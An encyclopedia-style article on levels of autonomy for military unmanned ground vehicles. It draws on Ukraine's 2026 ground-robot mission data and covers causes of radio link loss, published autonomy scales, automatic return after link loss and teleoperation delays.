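# Levels of autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles: teleoperation, supervised action and automatic return after loss of the radio link

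## Ground robots, their operators and the radio link

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no driver on board. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, and fire weapons. A remote operator drives most of them. The operator watches video from the vehicle's cameras and sends steering commands over the control link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection. A link loss is an interruption long enough that the operator can no longer control the vehicle. The vehicle's response then depends on how much it can do alone, which several scales grade in levels of autonomy. Some vehicles have a fallback behaviour, such as stopping, continuing to a set point or driving back.

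Most of the recent experience comes from the war in Ukraine, and so do most of the numbers.

### Vehicles and missions

The common type of UGV is small and cheap. David Kirichenko, a freelance journalist, spent time with a ground-robot team of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade near Kharkiv and described its work for CEPA, a think tank. One of the team's vehicles weighs about 120 kg, or nearly 270 kg with its load. Such a machine costs about $10,000. It is slow, but its electric motors give off little heat for a thermal camera to pick up, and it carries far more than the heavy multirotor drones that Ukrainians call Baba Yaga, which lift about 10 kg. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives 200 to 300 kg as the load on a UGV mission. Other UGVs are converted armoured vehicles. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*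 (2024) lists a heavy Russian mine-clearing vehicle, the Prokhod-1, and two combat UGVs, one on the chassis of the BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle and one on the chassis of the T-72 tank.

Ground robots mainly carry supplies. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers using the view from an on-board camera, have made the ground near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The commander of the Kharkiv team told Kirichenko that he sends nobody within 5 km of the front if a robot can do the job.

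Evacuations by ground robot get more attention than their number would suggest. Defense News (2026) reported that in April 2026 a Ukrainian unit sent a robot into the contested strip near Lyman to fetch a 77-year-old woman whose house Russian forces had destroyed. In the same month, one medical battalion carried out six casualty evacuations by robot in a day. But soldiers cited in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) say ground robots carry out no more than 0.3% of all medical evacuations.

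Ryan (2026), a military analyst, lists other roles for ground robots that emerged from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman: reconnaissance, electronic warfare, deception, mine laying and clearance, breaching of obstacles, and attack with grenade launchers or with the vehicle itself as a bomb. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, relays a Ukrainian army claim that a single remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. None of this implies much autonomy. Ryan notes that the vehicles still needed human operators in an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, which involved dozens of ground robots and FPV drones.

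### How many missions, and who counted them

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count. Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) reproduces the series for the first ten months of 2026:

| Month | Missions | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | no figure for December |
| February | 7,960 | up 6% |
| March | 9,072 | up 14% |
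| April | 11,028 | up 22% |
| May | 14,059 | up 27% |
| June | 16,663 | up 19% |
| July | 19,935 | up 20% |
| August | 25,136 | up 26% |
| September | 28,491 | up 13% |
| October | 31,398 | up 10% |

That adds up to about 171,000 missions. For comparison, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) gives just over 2,900 for November 2025.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports a rise from 7,511 missions in January to 25,143 in August for the Defence Forces as a whole. The UA.News story on the AI-powered robot attributes the same figures to the National Guard, which is only one part of those forces. This is almost certainly a translation error, because the Polish version of the story, UA.News' *Film* (2026), has "ground robot missions" where the English has the National Guard. For the Guard itself, Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія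 за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) reports nearly 6,200 tonnes delivered and 499 soldiers evacuated, including the dead, but these totals also cover work by aerial drones.

The data come from the units, which log each mission in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and specialists from Brave1, a defence-technology platform, verify it, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. A verified mission earns points that the unit can spend on equipment, so units have good reason to log every mission that qualifies. The Kyiv Independent adds that units enter *successful* missions into the system. If failed missions are left out, the series cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The number of armed missions in the series is also unclear, because the ministry first described the March figure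 as "combat and logistical" missions and later listed the same figure under "logistics and evacuation".

Part of the growth reflects more units taking part. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports that missions rose from January to May while the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230. On those figures, the average unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the growth up to May came from more units using robots rather than more missions per unit.

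Defense News reported in spring that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted 25,000 UGVs in the first half of 2026, but that number looks like a target that the ministry had not clearly reached two months after the deadline. In June the defence minister of the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, was still saying "we are contracting", as quoted in Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026). In late August the ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) put the total since January at "more than 22,000", nearly twice the figure for all of 2025. Contracted vehicles have also not necessarily been delivered.

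### The control link

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist with the call sign "Flash" who was then an adviser to Fedorov, said in spring 2026 that communications were the most important, most pressing and most difficult issue for ground robots, whereas any workshop can make a chassis (Censor.NET, *Development of unmanned ground vehicles hampered by communications*). He says that a robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes out of control (Euromaidan Press, *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, 2026).

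Beskrestnov is a radio specialist, which may be a reason to discount his view a little. In dev.ua's *We want robots to take the first blow* (2026), he blames an earlier slump in the use of ground robots partly on maintenance. Crews abandoned vehicles with minor faults because they had neither spare parts nor technicians. The Kharkiv team needs about a week to rework each new vehicle for the front, and has fitted one robot with a hook to tow home others that have broken down or caught a cable in their tracks. But the team's commander also described a mission that supports Beskrestnov's view. He was navigating for another unit, which relied on Starlink alone, while a robot carried a casualty across 1.7 km of exposed ground. The vehicle had no mechanical fault, but the connection dropped every five metres or so and the trip took two and a half hours. Taken literally, those figures mean some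 340 interruptions, one every 26 seconds. The commander guessed that 95 of 100 such missions would fail.

The radio link starts at the operator's station, where the Kharkiv team puts two people, a driver and a navigator. Russian jamming often blocks GPS, so they navigate by trees, towers and roads, with the help of video from a small drone overhead.

Commands can then travel to the vehicle by several routes:

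- **Radio.** The simplest form is one radio at the station and one on the vehicle. In a mesh network every radio can also pass on traffic for the others, so the signal can hop around an obstacle. The team's typical range is about 7 km.
- **Relays.** A relay is a radio in between that receives the signal and sends it on. The team sometimes drives a second robot forward for this purpose, and a small aircraft with a transmitter extends the range to 30 km.
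- **Satellite.** A terminal on the vehicle connects to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Distance from the operator stops mattering, but the terminal needs a view of the sky.
- **Fibre.** An optical cable runs from the station to the vehicle. Jammers have no effect on it, though it can snag or break. The Russian Impulse UGV can use either fibre or mesh radio, according to Janes.

An onboard computer turns the commands into motor movements and sends video back. It may also choose the route for the radio signal. The team's delivery robot, for example, has 16 connection points and automatically switches to whichever gives the best link. Video needs far more capacity than steering commands, so a weakening link usually degrades the picture first. The operator can therefore lose sight of the surroundings while the vehicle would still respond to commands.

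Russian operators face the same choices. One told TASS, a state news agency, that with a satellite link his robots can go anywhere "if it's not raining, if the sky is clear". He also praised ordinary radio with a repeater, on a low frequency that he considers very hard to jam.

### Why the link fails

Some causes of link loss depend on the vehicle's location, and moving the vehicle can restore contact only in those cases.

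| Cause | Does it depend on the vehicle's place? | What brings the link back |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, building or trees between the antennas | Yes | Moving, often only a few metres |
| Too great a distance from the station or relay | Yes | Driving back, or a relay further forward |
| Trees above a satellite terminal | Yes | Open sky |
| Antenna tilted or facing the wrong way | Partly; slope and heading both count | Turning, or level ground |
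| Jamming of the link | Only at the scale of the jammed area | Leaving the area, or an end to the jamming |
| Satellite terminal without its own position | Usually as for jamming | Restored satellite positioning |
| Heavy rain on a satellite link | Hardly | Waiting |
| Damage to the vehicle's radio or antenna | No | Repair |
| Damage to the operator's station | No | A second station |

Obstacles routinely disrupt the radio link because a ground robot's antenna sits close to the ground, where a low rise, a house or a row of trees can block the signal. A drone can fly above these obstacles, which is why Beskrestnov puts the control range of ground robots well below that of aerial ones. Reception can change over very short distances, as the casualty run shows, so a vehicle without contact may be a few metres from a spot where the link works. Most antennas also radiate better in some directions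 than in others, so a vehicle that returns to the same spot at a different angle may not get the same signal.

Jamming affects a much larger area. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's description of a Russian system, Volna Kupol Garant, that beams interference from the ground at the satellites on 14 to 14.5 GHz. It disrupts reception at the satellite, so a terminal can lose its connection even under a clear sky. One system covers up to 20 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 2.5 km. A vehicle in the middle would still be inside the jammed area after backing up twenty metres. Returning to where its link last worked may not restore the connection either, if the jammer came on after the vehicle had passed that point.

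The link can also return while the vehicle stands still. A Ukrainian drone commander said his Starlink drones "flew without problems" as soon as his unit had struck one of these jammers (Geo News, *Russia deploys new jammers to block Starlink used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026). The jammers in that report protect Russian towns and bases against long-range aerial drones, so it is uncertain how often ground robots encounter them. However, they are becoming more common and harder to spot. Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, cites Beskrestnov's more recent estimate of 25 square kilometres for each jammer and says that Russia now camouflages them.

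A jammer can also break the satellite link indirectly. The commander in Kharkiv points out that a Starlink terminal uses GPS to locate itself before it can connect, so an attack on GPS may be enough. This is a serious problem for a robot because the interference that cuts off its operator may also leave it unable to determine its position.

Finally, an attack may hit the equipment, including the operator's. Both armies have good reason to look for operators' positions. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed strikes on 13 Russian drone control posts in November 2026 alone, according to LB.ua's *Російські ППО та склади боєприпасів* (2026). After such a strike, the vehicle may be undamaged and within good radio range, but in the open with nobody to control it.

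### A supply run

This example is invented, but its loads and distances are in the ordinary range. At dusk, a crew unloads a tracked UGV from a van 5 km short of a forward position. The UGV carries 200 kg of water, batteries and ammunition. The driver and the navigator sit in a cellar nearby, and a mesh radio on a mast beside the van relays their commands. Every second, the vehicle records its position and whether the link is working.

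The track crosses open fields for 3 km, and the picture is clear. Then the track bends left behind a line of trees, which stands between the vehicle and the mast. The picture breaks up and freezes. The vehicle rolls another 20 m and stops, with 2 km still to go. Its last point of contact, the last recorded position at which the control link worked, is at the bend behind it.

If the trees caused the video to freeze, reversing the vehicle 20 m would restore it. The driver in the cellar cannot tell whether they did, because the frozen frame would look the same if a jammer had come on or a drone had just hit the vehicle.

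## What scales of autonomy measure

In the supply run, the vehicle stopped 20 m past the last point where its link worked. With suitable software, it could drive those 20 m back on its own. A driver in a cellar had made every steering decision until the picture froze, and the software would have to make all of them from then on. Such a vehicle may be at the lowest level of autonomy or nearly the highest, depending on which published scale is used.

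Much of the trouble comes from the word "level", which people use for three different quantities:

- who decides, the operator or the software
- how hard the task is
- how long the vehicle can go without a person.

A high value for one of these measures implies little about the others. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) gives the example of a washing machine. It completes a wash cycle without human help, but people would not call it highly autonomous, because its task is easy and its surroundings never change. A bomb-disposal robot on a cable, by contrast, does difficult work but makes no decisions.

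### Who decides

The best-known scale predates modern ground robots. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, then at MIT, drew it up in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, paraphrased here from the version that Sheridan published in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human makes every decision and takes every action |
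| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

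The scale measures only how a person and a computer divide decisions. It does not measure difficulty, so a thermostat can score as high as a self-driving tank. It also assumes that the person and the computer can communicate. Levels 2 to 6 require an operator who can respond, and levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the computer reports to the operator. When the radio link is lost, the operator can neither respond nor receive reports. Most of the ten levels then become unavailable or indistinguishable, and the vehicle can only do nothing or act alone.

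In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the idea separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level, which suits ground robots much better than a single number. The delivery robot near Kharkiv, for example, picks the best of its 16 radio connection points without asking anyone, while its driver steers it by hand. One machine can therefore be near the top of the scale for choosing a radio path and at level 1 for choosing where to go.

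The US Defense Department went the other way and simplified. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* of 2011 has four levels:

1. **Human operated.** The operator makes all the decisions.
2. **Human delegated.** The vehicle performs some functions by itself, such as engine control, once a person has switched them on.
3. **Human supervised.** The vehicle can also start actions in response to what its sensors detect, within the task it has been given.
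4. **Fully autonomous.** The vehicle turns goals into tasks and performs them without human interaction, though a person can still step in or change the goals.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a volume of definitions, uses some of the roadmap's terms differently. In it, "human-delegated" means that people interact with the machine mainly by giving it tasks, whereas in the roadmap a vehicle with little more than an automatic engine control can qualify. A buyer and a manufacturer could therefore agree on a "human-delegated" robot and have quite different machines in mind.

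Huang also defines four modes of operation. In remote control, the operator watches the vehicle directly. In teleoperation, the operator relies on sensor feedback and either controls the vehicle's actuators or continuously sets it small goals. A semi-autonomous vehicle can operate by itself between interactions with people. A fully autonomous vehicle adapts to conditions and completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

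The five "levels of control" in the same volume instead grade the operator's authority. An operator with level-one control only receives imagery second-hand. Level three adds control of the sensors and other payload, level four adds driving, and level five covers everything from launch to recovery. A soldier can have level-five control over a vehicle with no autonomy.

### How hard the task is

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) sorts ground robots into four classes. The committee's job was to judge whether the technology was ready for Future Combat Systems, a US Army modernisation programme. Since it could find no specific operational requirements for the robots, it made up an example vehicle for each class and judged the technology against that. It also rated how much each class needs various technologies, from 0 for no need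 to 5 for high need. The ratings for communications are in the last column:

| Class | Example vehicle | What the vehicle does itself | Need for communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | "Searcher", a small robot for buildings and tunnels | Climbs stairs, rights itself after a rollover | 5 |
| Semi-autonomous preceder/follower | "Donkey", a supply carrier | Follows a marked trail, goes round obstacles | 3 |
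| Platform-centric autonomous | "Wingman", which accompanies a crewed combat vehicle | Finds its way, observes, defends itself | 3 |
| Network-centric autonomous | "Hunter-Killer", a team of vehicles | Carries out missions as part of a network | 5 |

As autonomy increases on this scale, the need for communications first falls and then rises again. A network-centric vehicle needs little human control but depends on data from the rest of the network. More autonomy therefore does not always mean fewer problems when the radio fails.

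The classes reflect both how decisions are divided between human and vehicle and how difficult the task is. The Donkey, for instance, would carry at least 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) over a round trip of 50 km or more, along a trail that a person had marked electronically. It could leave the trail by up to 1 km to get round an obstacle, and it would ask for guidance when something unexpected happened. The committee's requirements for an autonomous vehicle were much stricter. It had to travel between two points without help, over distances from a few kilometres to a hundred, and carry out its mission in a hostile environment. Among other things, nobody should be able to disable it by throwing a blanket over its sensors. It also had to have lethal or non-lethal weapons for self-defence, so an unarmed supply robot would not qualify even if it crossed 100 km of rough country by itself.

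Difficulty matters but is hard to measure. The National Research Council committee found no quantitative standards, metrics or procedures for judging how well UGVs drove off-road. Speed was a poor substitute. Researchers had reported speeds of up to 35 km/h, but the vehicles had generally reached the higher speeds on known, benign terrain, where human drivers in similar conditions reached up to 60 km/h. The committee thought that no meaningful comparison was possible without knowing the terrain, the conditions and what information the vehicle had in advance. These findings are more than 20 years old and the vehicles have improved, but a level of autonomy is still hard to compare with another if it is reported without a description of the ground. Advance information also matters for automatic return, because the vehicle has just driven over the ground it must cross.

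### ALFUS and its score

The most thorough attempt to separate the different quantities came from a working group that NIST, the US standards institute, convened in 2003. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), covers vehicles on land, in the air and at sea. The group originally called its central concept "levels of autonomy" but later changed the name to "contextual autonomous capability", which has three axes:

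- **Human independence** is the level of autonomy in the narrow sense. Its metrics include the share of mission time during which people interact with the vehicle, the share of the plan that people made, the operator's workload, and how detailed the orders are.
- **Mission complexity** depends on matters such as the number of subtasks, the number of vehicles that have to work together, and how much the vehicle must replan on the way.
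- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles, enemy action and radio interference, among other things.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity is quite elegant. It is the number of moves open to the vehicle divided by the number that are correct:

complexity = possible moves ÷ correct moves

In the middle of a flat field every move is correct, so complexity is 1. If only three of twelve possible headings avoid the ditches, it is 4. If no move is correct, it is infinite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out how difficult the correct moves are. The ratio can be 1 both on a wide bridge and on one only 5% wider than the vehicle, although the narrow bridge is much harder to cross. They therefore proposed rating this difficulty separately.

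Each axis runs from 0 to 10. For human independence, the working group described a few reference points and left users to define the levels around them:

| Level, roughly | What people do | Share of time people interact with the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive by remote control | No figure given |
| 1 | Decide, and provide waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4 | Approve decisions, and provide tactical goals | 36–65% |
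| 7 | Provide strategic goals, while the vehicle informs them | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Approaching zero |

To get a score, an evaluator splits the mission into tasks and the tasks into subtasks, then scores each of the smallest subtasks on every relevant metric. Metrics can have different weights. The scores for the subtasks are combined into a score for the task, and so on up to the mission. Huang and colleagues work through one subtask of a reconnaissance mission, moving to a standoff position. It scores 6 on one metric of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

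(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

This score looks more exact than it is, because the same two judgements about the subtask give different results depending on how they are weighted and averaged. The calculation divides by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With the published method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Elsewhere in the same document, the working group allows only weights of zero and one until it has better guidelines, which would make the score 7.

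Averaging can also hide a fatal weakness. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out complex tactical behaviour, however good its planning software is. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score here instead of the average. They are also sceptical about merging the three axes into one number, which they call "probably an over-simplified index". In their example, scores of 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence add up to 15, and so do scores of 7, 2 and 6. The first vehicle does a simple job in moderately difficult surroundings with little help, while the second does a complex job in easy surroundings with somewhat more help, so a commander who needed one would not accept the other as equivalent.

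### How long a vehicle can go without a person

The ALFUS share of interaction time seems to measure this, but it leaves out how the time is distributed. An operator who helps for six seconds in every minute is busy 10% of the time, and so is one who helps for six minutes in a row and then leaves the vehicle alone for the rest of the hour. On the casualty run near Kharkiv, where the link dropped about every 26 seconds, the vehicle that needed help every minute would have been in constant trouble, while the other might have got through. Huang and colleagues mention a possible alternative that would be far more useful for link loss than a percentage. They call it "neglect tolerance", which is roughly how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator attends to something else.

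The scale for road vehicles deals with the absence of a person more directly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it as J3016. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** a human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, but the driver has to supervise all the time.
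- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving while it is engaged, including watching for obstacles. A person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving and also handles its own failures, within limits such as a certain area or certain weather.
- **Level 5:** the same, without those limits.

In J3016, "fallback" is the response when the driving system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Up to level 3, a person is responsible for this response. From level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. The 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The usual example is a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder.

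The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a vehicle out of radio contact, since a level-3 system relies on somebody who can take over. But the minimal risk condition does not transfer easily to a battlefield. SAE had crashes in mind, and stopping usually minimises the risk of a crash. A robot that stops in an open field under enemy drones is unlikely to hit anything, but it remains exposed to attack. A military designer has to decide which risks to count, and the minimal risk condition may be a stop behind cover, where the link last worked, or back at the start. Under any of these definitions, a vehicle that is driving back is still carrying out the fallback and has not yet reached its minimal risk condition.

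### The vehicle that drives itself back

The example used here is a teleoperated vehicle whose crew switched on automatic return before it set off. When the radio link fails, the vehicle drives back along the route it recorded on the way out, without trying to detect obstacles. None of the scales has an entry for exactly this kind of vehicle, so the placements below are interpretations, and some are debatable.

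| Scale | While the driver steers | While the vehicle drives back |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 | 7 or higher; 5 if consent before the mission counts |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Low for choosing and carrying out actions | High for carrying out; disputed for choosing |
| Defense Department roadmap | Human operated | Human delegated or human supervised |
| National Research Council | Teleoperated | Still teleoperated |
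| ALFUS, human independence | About 0 | From about 4 to nearly 8 |
| ALFUS, mode of operation | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomous, or no mode at all |
| SAE J3016 | 0 | No level; 4 if it handled obstacles and its own failures |

The biggest source of disagreement is whether a decision made in advance still counts when the vehicle acts. The crew chose automatic return an hour ago, and nobody has made a decision since. If their choice still counts, the vehicle is carrying out an approved plan, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and "delegated" in the roadmap. If only decisions at the moment of action count, the software detected the loss and started driving by itself. That fits "supervised" in the roadmap, except that the supervisor no longer has live video.

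The ALFUS metrics divide in the same way. Suppose an evaluator gives three of them equal weight. The vehicle gets 10 for interaction time, because nobody interacts with it, and perhaps 3 for the detail of its orders, because it follows a set route. The third metric is who made the plan. The vehicle could get 0, because a human driver chose every metre of the route, or 10, because no human planned the return journey as such. The same behaviour could therefore average 4.3 or 7.7.

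Scales also differ in whether they describe a vehicle or its operation at a given moment. The National Research Council committee classified vehicles, so a teleoperated robot is still classed as teleoperated when its radio is dead. The committee addressed loss of contact in a note to a table. A teleoperated vehicle's need for path planning is normally rated 0, but it rises to 2 when the vehicle loses contact with its operator. The ratings for tactical skills and learning rise from 1 to 2. These needs are still modest, below the 3 that the committee gave a follower vehicle for path planning. The Searcher would simply "go into a fail-safe mode" after a loss of communications, but the committee did not specify what that mode would involve.

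Huang and colleagues distinguish a nominal ALFUS level, which describes the vehicle or task in general, from an instantaneous one, which changes during the mission. They left the details open, and if the level is averaged over the whole mission, a worse radio can raise it even though the software is the same. Suppose the supply robot drives 3 km out at 6 km/h under human control, which takes 30 minutes, and then loses the radio link. If it reverses 20 m and regains the link, the operator has been driving for over 99% of the time, and the vehicle belongs at the remote-control end of the scale. If the link stays down and the vehicle drives all the way home at the same speed, the operator's share falls to 50%, which is around level 4.

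The remaining difference is about difficulty. Huang lists "scripted operation", in which a machine runs through a preprogrammed sequence without adapting to changes, among the working group's unresolved issues. The draft definition excludes it from the modes of operation. A vehicle that replays its recorded track and would drive into a newly fallen tree looks very much like scripted operation. One that detected the tree and went round it would fairly clearly count as semi-autonomous. J3016 separates the two vehicles even more sharply. From level 3 up, the system must watch for obstacles and respond to them, which the first vehicle cannot do. Levels 1 and 2 require a supervising driver, which it lacks, so it fits neither group. No road authority would allow such a vehicle, though it may be sensible on a battlefield.

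On balance, "teleoperated, with an automated fallback" is a better description than any of the levels. It covers both the normal state and the exception, and it does not credit the vehicle with its driver's judgement. Huang describes the same reliance on human judgement in vehicles that follow a leader. A robot without a known path may treat tall grass as an obstacle and crawl through it, whereas one following a path that a human has just driven can keep up its speed. A returning vehicle has such a path, so its task is much easier than finding a new way to the same place.

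### The case against levels, and the reply

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. A task force of the board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels. It found the levels "not particularly helpful" for design, and even counterproductive, for two main reasons. They draw attention to the computer when what matters is how the computer and the operator work together. They also suggest that intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that a designer can build a class of vehicle to run at one step for a whole mission.

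The vehicle that returns automatically after losing its radio link illustrates the second problem. A designer who aims for "teleoperated" has no reason to consider what happens when teleoperation becomes impossible, because the label covers the whole mission and the loss affects only one part of it.

The task force proposed replacing the levels with a framework that views a system in three ways. The first view covers the scope of control at different echelons of command. The second follows the mission over time, since the division of work between human and computer may change from phase to phase. The third sets out the trade-offs of each design choice. The mission timeline is the useful view here because it can treat loss of the radio link as a separate phase, for which someone must specify what the human and the computer each do.

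This approach also changes what autonomy means. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing for industry, repeats the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, defines it more plainly as automating a particular function within programmed limits. On this definition, automatic return is an autonomous capability, whatever the rest of the vehicle can do. The board named automatic return to base after loss of communications as proven but underused. The same list includes automated take-off and landing, so the board was probably thinking mostly of aircraft, and applying "proven" to ground robots would require separate evidence.

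In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues rejected the idea that autonomy has a single dimension. They separated self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, which is the ability to manage without outside help. A vehicle that loses its radio link immediately becomes self-directed, whether or not it is self-sufficient.

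Some of this criticism is a little unfair to ALFUS. By 2007 its working group had separated the axes, warned against a single index and accepted that levels change during a mission. But it also allowed every programme to define its own levels, so ALFUS was not much of an improvement as a common language. The group gave examples with eight and eleven levels, while the contractors for Future Combat Systems used five.

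The reply to the critics is that people other than designers also need a vocabulary. Huang and colleagues report that military users had struggled for years to find a common way to express their requirements. They wanted something simple enough to explain to decision-makers, and a more detailed tool that developers and testers could use to check whether a vehicle met its specification. The National Research Council committee had to invent categories before it could judge whether the technology was ready. Lawyers need boundaries too. California, for example, has used SAE levels 3 to 5 to define which test vehicles require a permit as autonomous vehicles. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels in 2018 as a research tool for describing design choices and studying their effects on operators.

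Both sides seem to be right about their own users. A category is adequate for deciding which rules apply or which budget covers a vehicle, but it is a poor specification. For example, a contract for a supply robot that specifies only "semi-autonomous operation" leaves the return after link loss undefined. The buyer would do better to list the functions and state whether the operator or the vehicle performs each one with the link up and with the link down. Testers could then cut the link and check each function. The list would also need to describe the terrain, because otherwise a manufacturer could pass the test on flat, paved ground.

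Everyday military language is much less precise than any of these schemes. Ukraine's monthly figures for 2026 give one total for all ground-robot missions, without separating those in which the vehicle drove itself. The Ukrainian robot that made headlines that year was described as "AI-powered", which could refer to its steering, aiming or video processing. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, is more precise. It classifies weapon systems as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous according to who selects the targets, so it has no category for an unarmed supply vehicle that drives itself back.

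## Teleoperation

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines teleoperation as the real-time remote control of robots by a human operator through communication networks. Real-time control is demanding because the operator adjusts steering and speed from moment to moment, which requires a continuous flow of pictures from the vehicle and commands to it. An operator who picks a point on the screen and lets the vehicle drive there is using supervised action instead.

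### The control loop

Every correction goes through the same steps:

1. The camera takes a picture.
2. A computer on the vehicle compresses it.
3. The control link carries it to the operator's station.
4. The station decodes and displays it.
5. The operator notices something, decides and moves the stick.
6. The link carries the command back.
7. The motors or the steering respond.

The next picture shows the result, and the operator corrects again. Each step takes time, and the delays add up.

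On a good network, video reaches the operator quickly. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) describes a test in which a car merged the views of three front cameras into one video and sent it over 5G. The total delay stayed below 100 milliseconds for about 90% of the frames. H.264 and H.265 compression, which mostly transmit what has changed since earlier frames, kept a better and steadier picture than MJPEG, which compresses every frame separately.

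A robot at the front may have far less capacity. According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, and video quality suffers. Even a small shortfall can freeze the video. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a study of robots that steer catheters through blood vessels, used a video stream of 30 megabits per second. In preliminary tests, a link of 25 megabits per second froze the picture so badly that the researchers left this setting out of the main experiment. Unless the vehicle reduces its video rate before the link weakens, the operator may go from a good picture to none with little warning.

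The last step in teleoperation, the vehicle's response to a command, can be the slowest. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the response of a real vehicle over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was usually low but reached 750 ms. Much of the steering response depended on the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism, which a better radio would not speed up. The paper describes the system as safe only below 20 km/h.

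### Distance driven blind

The vehicle keeps moving while pictures and commands are on their way. The distance it covers is simple to calculate:

blind distance = speed × delay

At 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second, a delay of one second costs 2.8 m.

| Speed | Delay 0.1 s | Delay 0.3 s | Delay 0.75 s | Delay 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 2.1 m | 2.8 m |
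| 20 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.7 m | 4.2 m | 5.6 m |

Stopping takes longer because the operator must also react and the vehicle must brake. If the link and machinery add 0.8 seconds, the operator reacts in 0.7 seconds, and the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 5.5 m to stop from 10 km/h and 13.5 m from 20 km/h, measured from the point where an obstacle comes into view. If the operator can recognise a ditch only 5 m ahead, the vehicle has to stay below about 9 km/h. The same operator driving on board, without the 0.8-second delay, could go at nearly 14 km/h.

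Delay affects steering more than these distances suggest. After a correction, the screen still shows the vehicle heading the wrong way for a moment. The operator steers harder, the vehicle overshoots, and the next correction also comes too late. People can cope with slight delays by predicting how the vehicle will respond, according to *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023). With large delays they can no longer do this, and the control loop between operator and vehicle becomes unstable.

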